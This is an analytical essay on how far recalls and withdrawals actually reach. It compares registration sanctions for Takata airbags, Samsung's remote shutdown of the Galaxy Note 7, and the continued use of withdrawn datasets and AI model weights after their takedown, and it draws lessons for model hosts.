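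The dates don't fit that explanation well. The Australian Capital Territory gained the power to refuse, suspend or cancel registrations only in January 2020 (ACT Government, *Registration suspensions for vehicles with unsafe airbags*, 2020). Queensland itself agreed to escalating penalties only in 2019, after a request from the commission (Queensland Government, *Replacing a defective Takata airbag*). New South Wales began suspending registrations in April 2020 (Drive, *Takata airbag crisis*).

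The early sanctions also covered very few cars. South Australia started in November 2018 with "alpha" airbags, the most dangerous type, and extended its ban to all airbags classed as critical only in August 2020 (South Australian Government, *All cars with “critical” defective Takata airbags to be refused registration*, 2020). Queensland also began with the higher-risk cars. In mid-2019, only 4,495 alpha airbags were left nationwide, compared with 599,443 others. Victoria had 1,130 of them among roughly 188,000 outstanding airbags. Replacing all 1,130 would have raised its completion rate by about 0.1 percentage points, while the gap with Queensland was 7.5 points. Sanctions could explain more of the gap only if owners of other cars expected to face them later.

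The gap had almost disappeared by February 2021, when manufacturers had replaced 93.41% of the airbags in Victoria and 93.73% in Queensland. Victoria had done little to penalise drivers in the meantime. In January 2020 it warned the owners of about 400 alpha cars that they might lose their registration (Premier of Victoria, *Victoria Acts To Take Deadly Airbags Off Our Roads*, 2020). It later cancelled 110 registrations, and late in the recall VACC, a motor trade body, was still urging it to cancel more. Victoria nevertheless finished ahead of New South Wales, where manufacturers had replaced 91.39%.

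Other differences between states could have caused the 2019 gap. Mazda had replaced 94% of its airbags by then and Mercedes-Benz only 53%, so a state's rate depended partly on which cars its residents drove. The manufacturers' deadline applied everywhere and probably explains more of the national result than registration sanctions do. The sanctions may have mattered most for the last few thousand cars, whose owners had ignored repeated warnings.

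### Japan's inspection rule

Japan offers better evidence because it applied a sanction similar to refusing registration to hundreds of thousands of cars on a single date. Inspectors had already been warning owners of unrepaired cars. From 1 May 2018, they refused to renew the inspection certificate of any unrepaired car in a high-risk group.

*At Vehicle Inspection, Rejection of Vehicles with Faulty Airbags* (2017), from the transport ministry (MLIT), sets out the procedure. When someone applies to renew an inspection certificate, a government computer checks whether the car is on the list. If it is, the office returns the application with a recall notice, unless the owner has a repair certificate from the manufacturer. Owners need the paper certificate because the database can take some time to register a repair.

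Many owners acted before the rule took effect. About 1.7 million unrepaired cars were in the high-risk group when the ministry announced the plan in August 2017, according to MLIT's *タカタ製エアバッグの更なるリコール改修促進策について* (2017). That number fell to 742,657 by the end of April 2018 and to 231,903 a year later, a further drop of 69%. The ministry's running tally, *タカタ製エアバッグ改修状況*, shows about 28,800 refusals over that year, or one for every 18 cars that left the list, so most owners evidently didn't wait to be turned away at inspection.

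The tally also allows a rough comparison with cars outside the rule, which makes the rule's effect look smaller. Owners of those cars faced no refusal but had them fixed almost as fast. In April 2018 Japan had about 1.64 million of these cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and manufacturers recalled some 640,000 more over the next year. By April 2019 about 782,000 of the 2.28 million were still unrepaired, a fall of 66%.

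However, the groups differed. The rule covered only cars that manufacturers had recalled by April 2016, so their owners had gone at least two years without responding, while many of the other owners had only just received their first letter. One would expect the first group to respond much more slowly, but it didn't. That is consistent with the rule having a substantial effect, but the tally can't show its size.

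Japan extended the rule to more cars in May 2020, and by the end of 2023 its overall repair rate had reached 99.6%. Gardner Business Media's *Japan Leads U.S. in Takata Airbag Inflator Replacements*, written when the known death toll was six, reports that about 70% of recalled cars in Japan already had new inflators, compared with 12% in the United States. Observers attributed the gap to cultural differences and Japan's tougher inspection law.

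### Free repairs and voluntary compliance in the United States

US manufacturers must write to owners and generally repair the defect for free, but federal law doesn't require individual owners to have the work done, as GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) explains. Rental companies, however, can't rent out cars with open recalls, and Maryland requires ride-hailing cars to have recall repairs every year, according to Smart Cities Dive. Otherwise, an owner can generally renew an unrepaired car's registration indefinitely.

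The *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, found that 61% of the cars and light trucks recalled by major manufacturers between 2010 and 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of reporting. The average for all types of vehicle recalled in 2024 was 73.4%, the highest in 11 years, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). NHTSA leaves exported, stolen and scrapped cars out of its completion rates. Both figures are far above the 6% for household products in people's homes.

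The American rate for Takata airbags was almost 80% by January 2024, the latest official figure. The closest Australian equivalent is the 96.5% calculated above. NHTSA's strategies had manufacturers contact owners at least once a month by several routes, and offer loan cars, towing and repairs at home. Even so, more than 4.8 million of the more than 40 million recalled cars still had the old airbags in 2026, according to CARFAX data in Car Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*. CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the owners of about 225,000 Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles were told by their maker to stop driving them, though this warning was not a legal ban.

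Besides registration rules, a shortage of replacement parts may help explain the gap with Australia. The American recall was much larger, and NHTSA had to ration parts, sending them first to the cars at greatest risk. Across US recalls generally, about 80% of vehicles are repaired when owners hear of an available remedy within 60 days, but only about 50% when the wait is a year or more. Remedies tend to take longer for large recalls. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of recalls had a remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of recalled vehicles.

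A car's age matters even more. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the completion rate was 84% when the oldest car in the recall was no more than three years old, about 63% when it was four to nine, and about 34% when it was ten or older. (NHTSA's summary table reverses the last two figures, but its data by model year show that the labels must be swapped.) Older cars have often changed owners, so the manufacturer may not know who owns them, and their owners seldom visit a dealer. Some Takata cars were 20 years old when manufacturers recalled them. Mercedes-Benz's average completion rate was 12.2% for its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% for its other recalls.

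Several American states have tried adding a recall notice to the registration renewal, without making the repair a condition. Maryland sent notices for more than a million vehicles, and by the end of the programme owners had fixed about 37% of the recalls listed. Nearly half of those repairs were for recalls at least two years old, so the notices apparently reached people whom earlier letters had missed. In Ohio, according to Auto Dealer Today, notices led to 2 million repairs out of 7.2 million open recalls, or about 28%. Neither state had a control group, and some owners would have acted anyway. But most of the listed recalls remained open, even though the notice came with a renewal form that owners had to deal with.

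### Bans in Germany and France

German authorities can take an unrepaired car off the road, but there is no good measure of how much this raises repair rates. The federal motor transport authority identifies the cars, and local registration offices decide whether to ban them. The federal authority sent local offices 1,538 letters in one Audi recall for a fault in the brake and stability control unit (KBA, 2020). It did not disclose how many cars were recalled or banned, and the recall was still open.

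Germany has used the power. The Truth About Cars' *Germany Tells Owners of Cheating Volkswagen Diesels to Get Their Cars Neutered* (2018) reports that officials in Hamburg and Munich took several Volkswagen and Audi diesels off the road because their owners hadn't had the emissions software corrected. Some owners had a reason to refuse the correction, which reportedly reduced performance. A new airbag doesn't reduce a car's performance, so the diesel case wouldn't be a close comparison even with better data.

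France adopted a rule like Japan's on 1 January 2026. Cars under a "stop-drive" warning for Takata airbags now fail the periodic inspection, while those with a less urgent recall pass with a reminder. The Connexion's *French contrôle technique test to also check for faulty airbags* cites the ministry's estimate that about 1.3 million cars were under the stop-drive warning, many of them still in regular use. Repair rates before and after the change could provide the large comparison that Germany lacks.

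### Why a compulsory check can work

A computer at a registration office or inspection centre can match the car's identification number against the recall list, even if the owner never read a recall letter. An owner can ignore a letter for years without any immediate inconvenience, but can't lawfully drive the car on public roads if the authority refuses to register it. Drivers have to pass the check anyway, so the authority doesn't have to look for them.

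Registration records help even where repair is voluntary, because manufacturers can use them to find owners' addresses. NHTSA gives this as the main reason vehicle recalls have higher completion rates than recalls of child seats and tyres. American states therefore already have the records that a compulsory check would need, but mostly use them to help manufacturers contact owners.

The check happens only when registration is renewed, so a driver who has just renewed can keep using a dangerous car until the next renewal is due. Drivers who don't register avoid the check. The provider of a hosted AI model can check every request, so this delay doesn't arise.

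Owners also need a way to comply. Refusing registration while parts are unavailable would stop people who had done nothing wrong from driving their cars. This would have been a serious problem in the United States, where parts were short for years. Japan's ministry told manufacturers to stock large quantities of parts before the rule took effect. Queensland dealt with the most dangerous cars first and, according to the Queensland Government's *Airbag safety recall*, gave owners several warnings before cancelling a registration.

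## The Galaxy Note 7: disabling a product remotely

The maker of a connected product can update it remotely at any time, whereas a registration office can take a dangerous car off the road only when its registration comes up for renewal. In the winter of 2016–17, Samsung used software updates to disable the Galaxy Note 7, a smartphone whose battery could catch fire. But American owners had already returned more than 93% of the phones by the time the shutdown began.

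### Two recalls and a faulty replacement

The Note 7 went on sale in August 2016, and on 2 September Samsung announced a recall of at least 2.5 million phones in ten markets. Almost two weeks later, existing owners' use of the phone had hardly changed, according to data from the research firm Apteligent reported in TechRadar's *Galaxy Note 7 owners aren't deterred from using their phones*. Some may have been waiting for a replacement. New Note 7s with a different battery became widely available in the United States on 21 September, and Samsung published *About Half of Recalled Galaxy Note7 Phones Already Exchanged* (2016) the next day. By 27 September the share had passed 60% in both the United States and South Korea, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016).

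Those early returns did little for safety. About 90% of the people who exchanged their phone chose another Note 7, so only about 6% of owners (0.6 × 0.1) had given up the model. Then some of the replacements caught fire too. Samsung ended production on 11 October, and two days later came a second recall. It covered about 1.9 million US phones, including the million in the first recall, as CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) explains. The 60% therefore refers to a different set of phones from the later figures, which come from Samsung's own dated statements:

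| Date | Recalled phones returned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2016 | over 60% (first recall, US and Korea) | second recall and US flight ban, 13–14 October |
| 4 November 2016 | nearly 85% (US) | 60% limit on charging, with repeated reminders |
| 9 December 2016 | over 93% (US) | update that stopped charging and mobile use, from 19 December |
| 11 January 2017 | over 96% (US) | further restrictions by Verizon |

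The 85% is already far above the 50% or so that CPSC reports for recalls in which the firm can contact virtually every buyer.

### How much the shutdown added

The disabling update can explain at most about the last three points of the rise in the return rate, from 93% to 96%. PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned* credits it with the whole rise from 85% to 96%, but 85% was the rate in early November, before even the milder update.

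Even those three points may have come more from the threat of a shutdown than from the shutdown itself. Of the four big US carriers, only T-Mobile sent the update in December, on the 27th. Fortune (2016) reported that AT&T and Verizon planned to start on 5 January and Sprint on 8 January. Many of the remaining phones could therefore have been disabled for only a few days when Samsung announced the 96%.

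The number of phones still outstanding shows the pace of returns more fairly. If the percentages apply to all 1.9 million US phones, about 285,000 were outstanding on 4 November, 133,000 on 9 December and 76,000 on 11 January. Owners returned 53% of the outstanding phones in the first five weeks and 43% in the next five, so returns did not visibly speed up after Samsung announced the shutdown. The second figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 56%, because the reported return rates were rounded to "over 93%" and "over 96%". The owners who held out until December were also probably harder to persuade, and without the threat of a shutdown the pace might have dropped much further.

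South Korea offers a rough comparison, because Samsung held back its toughest measures there. The return rate was only 85% on 20 December, according to SamMobile's *140,000 Galaxy Note 7s have not been returned yet in South Korea* (2016). *Samsung capping Galaxy Note 7 battery at 15 percent in Korea* (Farooqui, 2017) reports that the rate had reached 94% by 5 January. Samsung only then began limiting charging to 15%, and almost 97% of the Korean phones had come back before it blocked charging completely. Korea reached about the same return rate as the United States without a full shutdown. However, Samsung had hoped to finish its Korean refund and exchange programme by the end of the year, and a deadline may have led people to return their phones sooner.

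The effects of the other causes are even harder to separate. Throughout the second recall, owners could get a refund or a different phone, with a $100 credit if they chose another Samsung and $25 if they didn't. The US flight ban took effect within days of the second recall and the end of production, amid heavy publicity. Fortune (2016) describes booths that Samsung set up before airport security, where travellers could swap the phone. All of this happened between the 60% and 85% figures, and no return rate from mid-October shows how much the ban added.

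The evidence that the reminders increased returns is somewhat stronger. From November, a message appeared whenever an owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen. It reached whoever was using the phone, including second-hand buyers, without relying on an address list. Returns rose from 85% to 93% over the following weeks, but the same update also limited charging and Samsung ran full-page newspaper apologies in November, both of which could also have contributed. Some owners would have returned their phones anyway.

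### Unreturned phones and unusable phones

Return rates don't show how many phones still worked. A disabled phone in a drawer counts as unreturned, although its owner can no longer charge it. If Samsung had disabled all 76,000 unreturned US phones, the return rate would still have been 96%.

The measures also disabled different functions. The final US update stopped the phone from charging and from working as a mobile device, which addressed both the hazard and owners' reason for keeping the phone. The later block on charging in Korea still let owners use the phone while it was plugged into the wall, according to SamMobile.

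New Zealand's network operators cut off service without changing the phone's software. In November 2016 they announced they would blacklist every remaining Note 7 from the 18th, according to the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum's *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry*. They blocked each phone by its IMEI, a unique number they already used to refuse service to lost and stolen phones. All the country's mobile networks took part, so an owner could not avoid the block by changing provider or declining an update.

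But a blacklisted phone could still charge, and according to The Next Web's *Samsung blocks Galaxy Note 7 from New Zealand mobile networks* (2016), it still worked offline and on Wi-Fi. The block made the phone less useful without making the battery safer, so it helped only if the owner returned the phone or stopped using it. An estimated "few hundred" phones were still in use in New Zealand when the operators announced the block, according to SlashGear's *Galaxy Note 7 Will Soon Be Blacklisted By New Zealand Carriers*. Nobody seems to have published how many were returned afterwards.

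### Why Verizon refused

Verizon, the largest US carrier, announced on 9 December that it would not send the final update because a shutdown could create a new danger for people who had no other phone. *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices* (Pressman, 2016) quotes a statement in which the company said those customers might be unable to reach relatives or emergency services. Verizon particularly objected to disabling phones during the holiday travel season.

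This was a reasonable concern about timing, but a weaker argument for leaving the phones on indefinitely. Owners had been able to get a refund or a different phone for two months, and a battery fire could hurt people who had never agreed to the risk. Fortune (2016) reported that Verizon reversed its decision within a week without explaining why. Verizon (2016) scheduled the update for 5 January, 17 days after Samsung first made it available, so that customers could still call for help over the holidays.

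*Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2017) reports that, according to Verizon, "thousands" of its customers were still using a Note 7 in mid-January, having somehow avoided the update. Verizon planned to redirect all their outgoing calls to customer service, except 911 emergency calls. It also said it might bill them for the full price of the phone, because they had already received a refund.

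The call restriction addressed Verizon's original objection better than a delay did, because it made the phone nearly useless for ordinary calls but kept emergency calls available. Verizon could have pressured owners this way in December. Like New Zealand's block, though, the restriction did not stop the battery from charging.

### Repairing cars over the air

Car makers use the same kind of connection to repair cars instead of disabling them. In an over-the-air recall, the manufacturer sends corrected software through the car's internet connection, so the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have "very high completion rates" because owners have to do very little, but they gave no figure. Across all types of repair, about 61% of recalled cars and light trucks are fixed by the fifth quarter.

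Tesla's recalls give some idea of how completion rates differ between software updates and workshop repairs. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 includes 12 Tesla recalls, each measured after eight quarters. The five largest covered between about 29,000 and 1.1 million cars and had completion rates of 96.5% to 99.7%, with an average of about 98.6% weighted by number of cars. The other seven, none larger than 16,000 cars, had rates of 69.4% to 88.7%, with a weighted average of about 84.9%. The list doesn't give the type of repair, but the large recalls appear to have been software updates and the small ones workshop repairs.

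Comparing recalls by one manufacturer removes some differences between owners, but not differences in the defect or the age of the car. NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls because of factors like these, including parts shortages. Workshop repairs can also reach high completion rates. All nine of Toyota's recalls in the same list exceeded 90%, and dealers probably did most of those repairs.

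A more recent Tesla recall had an even higher rate, partly because of which cars it covered. In April 2026 the company began correcting a fault that could leave the rear-view camera image blank. *Tesla Backup Cameras Repaired Before Recall Announced* (2026) reports that 99.92% of about 219,000 cars had the new software before Tesla was due to post letters to owners in July, leaving about 175 without it. The fault was in a software version from 2026, but the cars dated from 2023 or earlier, so nearly all of them must have recently downloaded and installed the faulty version as an update. A recall of every car of the same age would include some that had been offline for months.

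Neither NHTSA nor GAO says which cars miss an over-the-air repair. They are probably cars in storage, cars without a working connection and cars whose owners never approve the installation. According to its report on completion rates, NHTSA treats any recall with an over-the-air remedy as high-risk for monitoring purposes, so it apparently doesn't assume that the updates will all be installed without oversight.

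Software alone also can't fix most defects. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla leads with 99% of recalls resolved via OTA updates in 2024* counts 14 over-the-air recalls among 401 US vehicle recalls that year, or 3.5%. Even Tesla has fixed only a third of all its recalls this way, according to a study reported by Carscoops. Similarly, no update could repair the Note 7's battery, so Samsung could only stop people from using the phone.

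Owners' incentives matter when using the car figures to predict how a shutdown would go. A Tesla owner who accepts an update gets a working camera, but a Note 7 owner who accepted the final update lost the use of the phone and so had a reason to avoid it.

### What a remote shutdown depends on

A product can be disabled remotely only if it has a live connection. An update can't reach a phone that is switched off or kept offline, although a phone that nobody charges or uses is also less dangerous. A phone that its owner uses every day but has cut off from updates is more worrying. Android Central's *There are still a few idiots left using the Galaxy Note 7* describes owners who were still using their phones in 2018 after skipping updates or modifying the software.

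Changing a product remotely also requires authority that the manufacturer may not have. Samsung wrote the final update, but US carriers decided when to send it to their customers. Tesla, by contrast, sends updates directly to its cars. New Zealand's mobile operators could refuse service without new software, but they couldn't stop the phones from charging.

Where the manufacturer depends on intermediaries, a single refusal can matter more than all the technical failures. Suppose that 10,000 recalled phones remain in use and that 90% of them connect regularly. Carriers serving 65% of those phones agree to send the update, and 95% of the phones that receive it install it. The share the manufacturer can disable is then:

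**0.90 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.56**

About 5,600 phones stop working. If the remaining carriers agree as well, the share rises to 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, or about 8,600 phones. Their refusal therefore leaves about 3,000 phones in use, roughly twice as many as poor connections and failed installations together. (All the numbers are invented.)

Cloud companies that serve an AI model on their own schedule are in the same position as these carriers.

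## Datasets and model weights that stayed in use after withdrawal

Samsung could disable a phone because it still connected to a network. Downloaded datasets and model weights work offline, so a publisher that withdraws them can do little more than delete its own copy and ask other people to delete theirs. Datasets have a longer record of withdrawals than model weights, and researchers have counted how often papers used two of the withdrawn datasets afterwards.

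### DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M

DukeMTMC consists of video of people on Duke University's campus. Its creators released it in 2016 to test software that tracks people across cameras. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released the same year to train face recognition, contains about 10 million photographs of faces from the internet. Both disappeared from their official websites in spring 2019, after critics showed that the people in them had not consented and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data.

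In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced what happened next. They found about 1,400 papers for each dataset that cited it or one of its better-known derivatives. They took a 20% sample, spread across the years of publication, and one of them read the sampled papers to record which version of the data, if any, each had used. In papers published in 2020, they found these uses:

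| Source of the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Models already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Scaling up from the sample gives about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in one year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team had no systematic way to find every derivative. Some of the researchers may have finished their work before the withdrawal and published it afterward, a delay that also affects citations of retracted papers.

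The withdrawals did not visibly reduce use. Of the 185 uses of DukeMTMC that the team could identify across all years, 73 were in 2020, as were 54 of the 113 uses of MS-Celeb-1M. But use might have grown even faster if the datasets had stayed online, and the study can't rule that out.

DukeMTMC stayed in use mostly through its derivatives. Only 14 of the 185 uses involved the original, so deleting it could directly affect less than 8% of them. Most researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for testing whether software can recognise the same person in different footage. It was still available for download and accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team had counted 135 papers that used the data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derivatives.

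Before 2020, the original MS-Celeb-1M accounted for about half of the identified uses of the dataset and its derivatives. In 2020 it accounted for a fifth. The takedown may have pushed researchers towards the derivatives, but many might have switched anyway, because the original contained many mislabelled faces, which the makers of several derivatives had tried to remove.

File-sharing copies seem to have contributed less to continued use. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) report in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it, but copies of the original can account for at most 11 of the 54 uses in 2020. Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC anywhere, yet that dataset had more uses than MS-Celeb-1M.

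Taking down the websites also removed the terms of use. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M had prohibited commercial use and the distribution of derivatives, but after April 2019 researchers could find it only in a web archive. Of 21 code repositories that offered models trained on the data, only three limited them to non-commercial use.

### A cleaned copy for a competition

A research competition required all participants to train their systems only on a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, so that the results would be comparable. According to Imperial College London's *Lightweight Face Recognition Challenge & Workshop* (2019), the organisers released this training data on 20 April 2019, at about the time Microsoft withdrew the original, and the competition ran until July. The organisers' paper for the October workshop, *Lightweight Face Recognition Challenge* (2019), still described the data as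 publicly available for research.

The organisers had cropped and aligned the faces in MS-Celeb-1M, used an existing face-recognition model to discard photographs that didn't match the rest of a person's set, and had people remove photographs that were still wrongly labelled. This left a dataset of 5.2 million images of 93,431 people, which was easier to use than the original and didn't depend on Microsoft's website.

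Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, then used a model that the same group had trained on this data. They knew about the withdrawal and explained that they wanted to study the privacy risks of a realistic system, and that leading systems relied on such data. They tested the model on 50 photographs each of 1,000 people from the training data and 1,000 others, mixed in with more than a million other faces. The model's top match was correct for 79.7% of the photographs of people in its training data and 75.7% of the photographs of the others.

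The gap could partly reflect other differences between the two groups, but it suggests that the model had become slightly better at identifying the people whose photographs Microsoft had collected, and deleting the photographs doesn't undo that. The gap was larger for women (6.8 percentage points) than for men (1.2).

### Withdrawals without a reason

Researchers can't easily tell whether to stop using a dataset if its website vanishes without explanation. Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut down. Three of the websites gave no explanation: those of DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and HRT Transgender, a set of links to YouTube videos. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke's student newspaper for breaking the university's rules on research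 with human subjects, but someone looking for the dataset might not see the apology. Shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested that MegaFace might violate a privacy law, its website said that the project had met its goals and that upkeep would be a burden.

Only the creators of Tiny Images, an MIT image dataset, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. They withdrew it in 2020 after an audit found slurs among the labels and many offensive pictures. By then, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), hundreds of computer-vision papers had used it. Luccioni and colleagues report that it still circulated in 2022, and that two popular datasets based on it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remained active. Nobody seems to have counted uses of Tiny Images before and after the notice, so there is no good evidence on whether the clearer request worked better.

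The same researchers propose a standard deprecation report that would explain the risk, set out a timeline, describe what will happen to the data and give people a way to appeal. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, and a central repository would record which were still in good standing. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) adds that a repository should keep the report and the original description on the dataset's permanent page, so the notice remains after the data is gone.

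Some creators have abandoned their datasets or have reasons not to criticise them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the datasets used to test AI systems, therefore proposes letting government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups issue deprecation notices and keep lists of deprecated datasets.

These proposals would remove a source of confusion, but they might not reduce use by much. After the 2019 withdrawals, some people asked on Reddit where they could still find the data. Peng and colleagues collected five of these posts, two of which mentioned the privacy investigations. One post was from a student who needed the data for a thesis. A notice doesn't meet that need unless it also points to a substitute.

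Checks by publishers would give researchers a stronger reason to stop using withdrawn datasets. Peng and colleagues suggest that conferences require authors to name their datasets and check whether the creators have withdrawn them. Journals have occasionally acted after publication. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes eleven papers in Springer Nature journals that used datasets of doubtful origin. *Scientific Reports* retracted three of these papers.

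### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The effects of a withdrawn dataset can spread much further through models than through papers. In December 2023 the non-profit LAION withdrew an index of online images after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Eight months later LAION published a new version with more than 2,000 links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the changes but said the next step was to withdraw the models that could still produce such imagery.

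The Stanford group had identified one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version of the image generator, as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. The company Runway had published its weights on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Runway deleted them on 29 August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer actively maintained.

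The timing suggests another motive, because only days earlier David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still publicly accessible. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised that possibility in its title. Runway's statement did not mention a hazard, so anyone who relied on it would have thought the model was merely old.

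In November 2025, more than a year after Runway deleted the original from the site, Hugging Face still listed a copy from a community account that described its contents as "legacy deprecated" models. The copy's download counter showed 2.36 million. Such counters include automated downloads, so they don't measure how many people use a model, but demand had clearly not disappeared.

### WizardLM-2

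A team at Microsoft Research Asia published the language model WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024. Microsoft withdrew it within hours, but too late to prevent its continued use. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, company policy required approval from a safety board that tests whether models can, for example, produce violent or disturbing content, but the team hadn't obtained that approval. In a statement of 16 April reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and said it was completing the test.

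By then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports. Companies that rent out access to open models also had copies. OctoAI offered the largest version after the withdrawal and ran its own toxicity test, as its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows. DeepInfra still listed a smaller version in April 2026.

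Microsoft hadn't checked whether WizardLM-2 was dangerous, and nobody had shown that it was. That probably made other companies more willing to keep it. They might have responded differently to a specific warning, and they would have been easy to contact, unlike private individuals with a copy. A developer that withdraws open weights can't switch off a commercial host's service, but it can ask the host to do so.

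### Models of real people

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models that reproduce the appearance of real people in May 2025. Many of these models were used to make sexual images without the subject's consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, where users had reposted them under uninformative names.

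The evidence for this case is unusually good because Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had recorded the deleted models and a digital fingerprint of each file. A journalist used their list to identify the copies. The count covers only one other site, so the number of reposted models may be higher.

The ban may have achieved something even if there were many more copies than were found. The copies found amount to about 10% of the deletions, and a casual user would have had trouble recognising them. It is unknown whether people made fewer abusive images because of the ban. Determined users kept access, and they may well have caused a large share of the harm.

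Civitai had also announced that uploaders would have "a short period of time" before it removed their models, and efforts to copy the models then intensified. A notice period gives people time to save copies of downloadable weights, so a host dealing with a serious hazard would do better to block downloads first and explain afterwards.

All three cases attracted attention because people reposted the models. If a developer deleted an obscure model and nobody reposted it, journalists would have had little to report, so these examples probably make reposting look more common than it is.

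### Derivatives and missing parents

Removing exact copies of a model still leaves its derivatives. People fine-tune open models, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, or merge several into one, and publish the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling family trees that vary widely in size. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) used 143 models from the family built on Qwen 2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, in an experiment on predicting performance. The full family may well be larger, and many of its members are merged models with more than one parent.

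To withdraw a whole family of models, a host would have to know which models belong to it. Hugging Face lets publishers name a base model in the model card, the page that describes a model, but the record is unreliable. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), human annotators had to look for the base model in the card, the repository or an accompanying paper. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, cards have also tended to get shorter with each generation of a family and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

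Deleted models leave an especially poor record. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) collected 1,048,575 entries from Hugging Face. When it couldn't open a model's configuration file, it put missing files, private repositories and deleted models into a single category. Someone who finds such a gap in a family tree can't tell whether the publisher withdrew the model because of a hazard or just made it private. (The number of entries is exactly what fits in an Excel sheet below a header row, so the list may have been cut off.)

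Small gaps add up over several generations. Let *q* be the chance that a model correctly names its parent, and suppose that this chance is the same at every step. Then for a model *d* steps away from the withdrawn original:

**chance of tracing it through the records = q^d**

If a hypothetical 70% of models named their parent correctly and errors were independent, a host could trace 70% of direct derivatives, 49% of those two steps away and 34% of those three steps away. In practice, errors probably cluster, since a publisher who leaves out one parent is likely to leave out others. Anyone trying to hide a model's origin would omit its parent on purpose.

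Datasets have the same problem. None of the 38 that Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier, and the team couldn't tell exactly which version was used in 42 of 446 papers.

Researchers are developing ways to infer ancestry from the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests whether one model descends from another by measuring their similarity, and compares parents, grandparents and unrelated models. This could help a host that already suspects a particular model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to rebuild the whole tree, but assumes that every model has exactly one parent and that no generation is missing. The first assumption is false for merged models, which have more than one parent, and the second is false once a withdrawn model is deleted, unless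 the host keeps a private copy for comparison.

### What hosts can still do

The simplest way for a model host to make new copies harder to get is to disable the download page. This also breaks any software that fetches the model from that page, at least until someone changes the address the software uses.

Hosts can also flag a model and leave it available. When Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down a model that Runway had published, calling it a leak of intellectual property, the site marked the repository as disputed and invited both companies to comment. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* shows that it reserved the right to disable the repository, then closed the case when Stability AI dropped its request. Hearing from both companies before deciding whether to disable the model was sensible for an ownership dispute, but if the model had been hazardous, people could have kept downloading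 it in the meantime.

File matching would let a host find exact copies even if they had been renamed. The host computes a fingerprint from the contents of each uploaded file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of withdrawn files. A journalist with a spreadsheet used this method to find more than 5,000 unaltered copies. But even a slight change to a file produces a different fingerprint, so a compressed or fine-tuned version would not match. Hosts would also have to share their lists and agree on what to block. Hugging Face's rules did not explicitly prohibit models of real people, so even an exact match with Civitai's list would not have shown that a model broke those rules.

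A warning shown at download would reach people who missed the developer's announcement, much as Zotero alerts an author who is about to cite a retracted paper. It could include the developer's reason for withdrawing the model and suggest a safer replacement. It would do little to stop someone who wants the model because of the hazard, and software that downloads models automatically might never display it.

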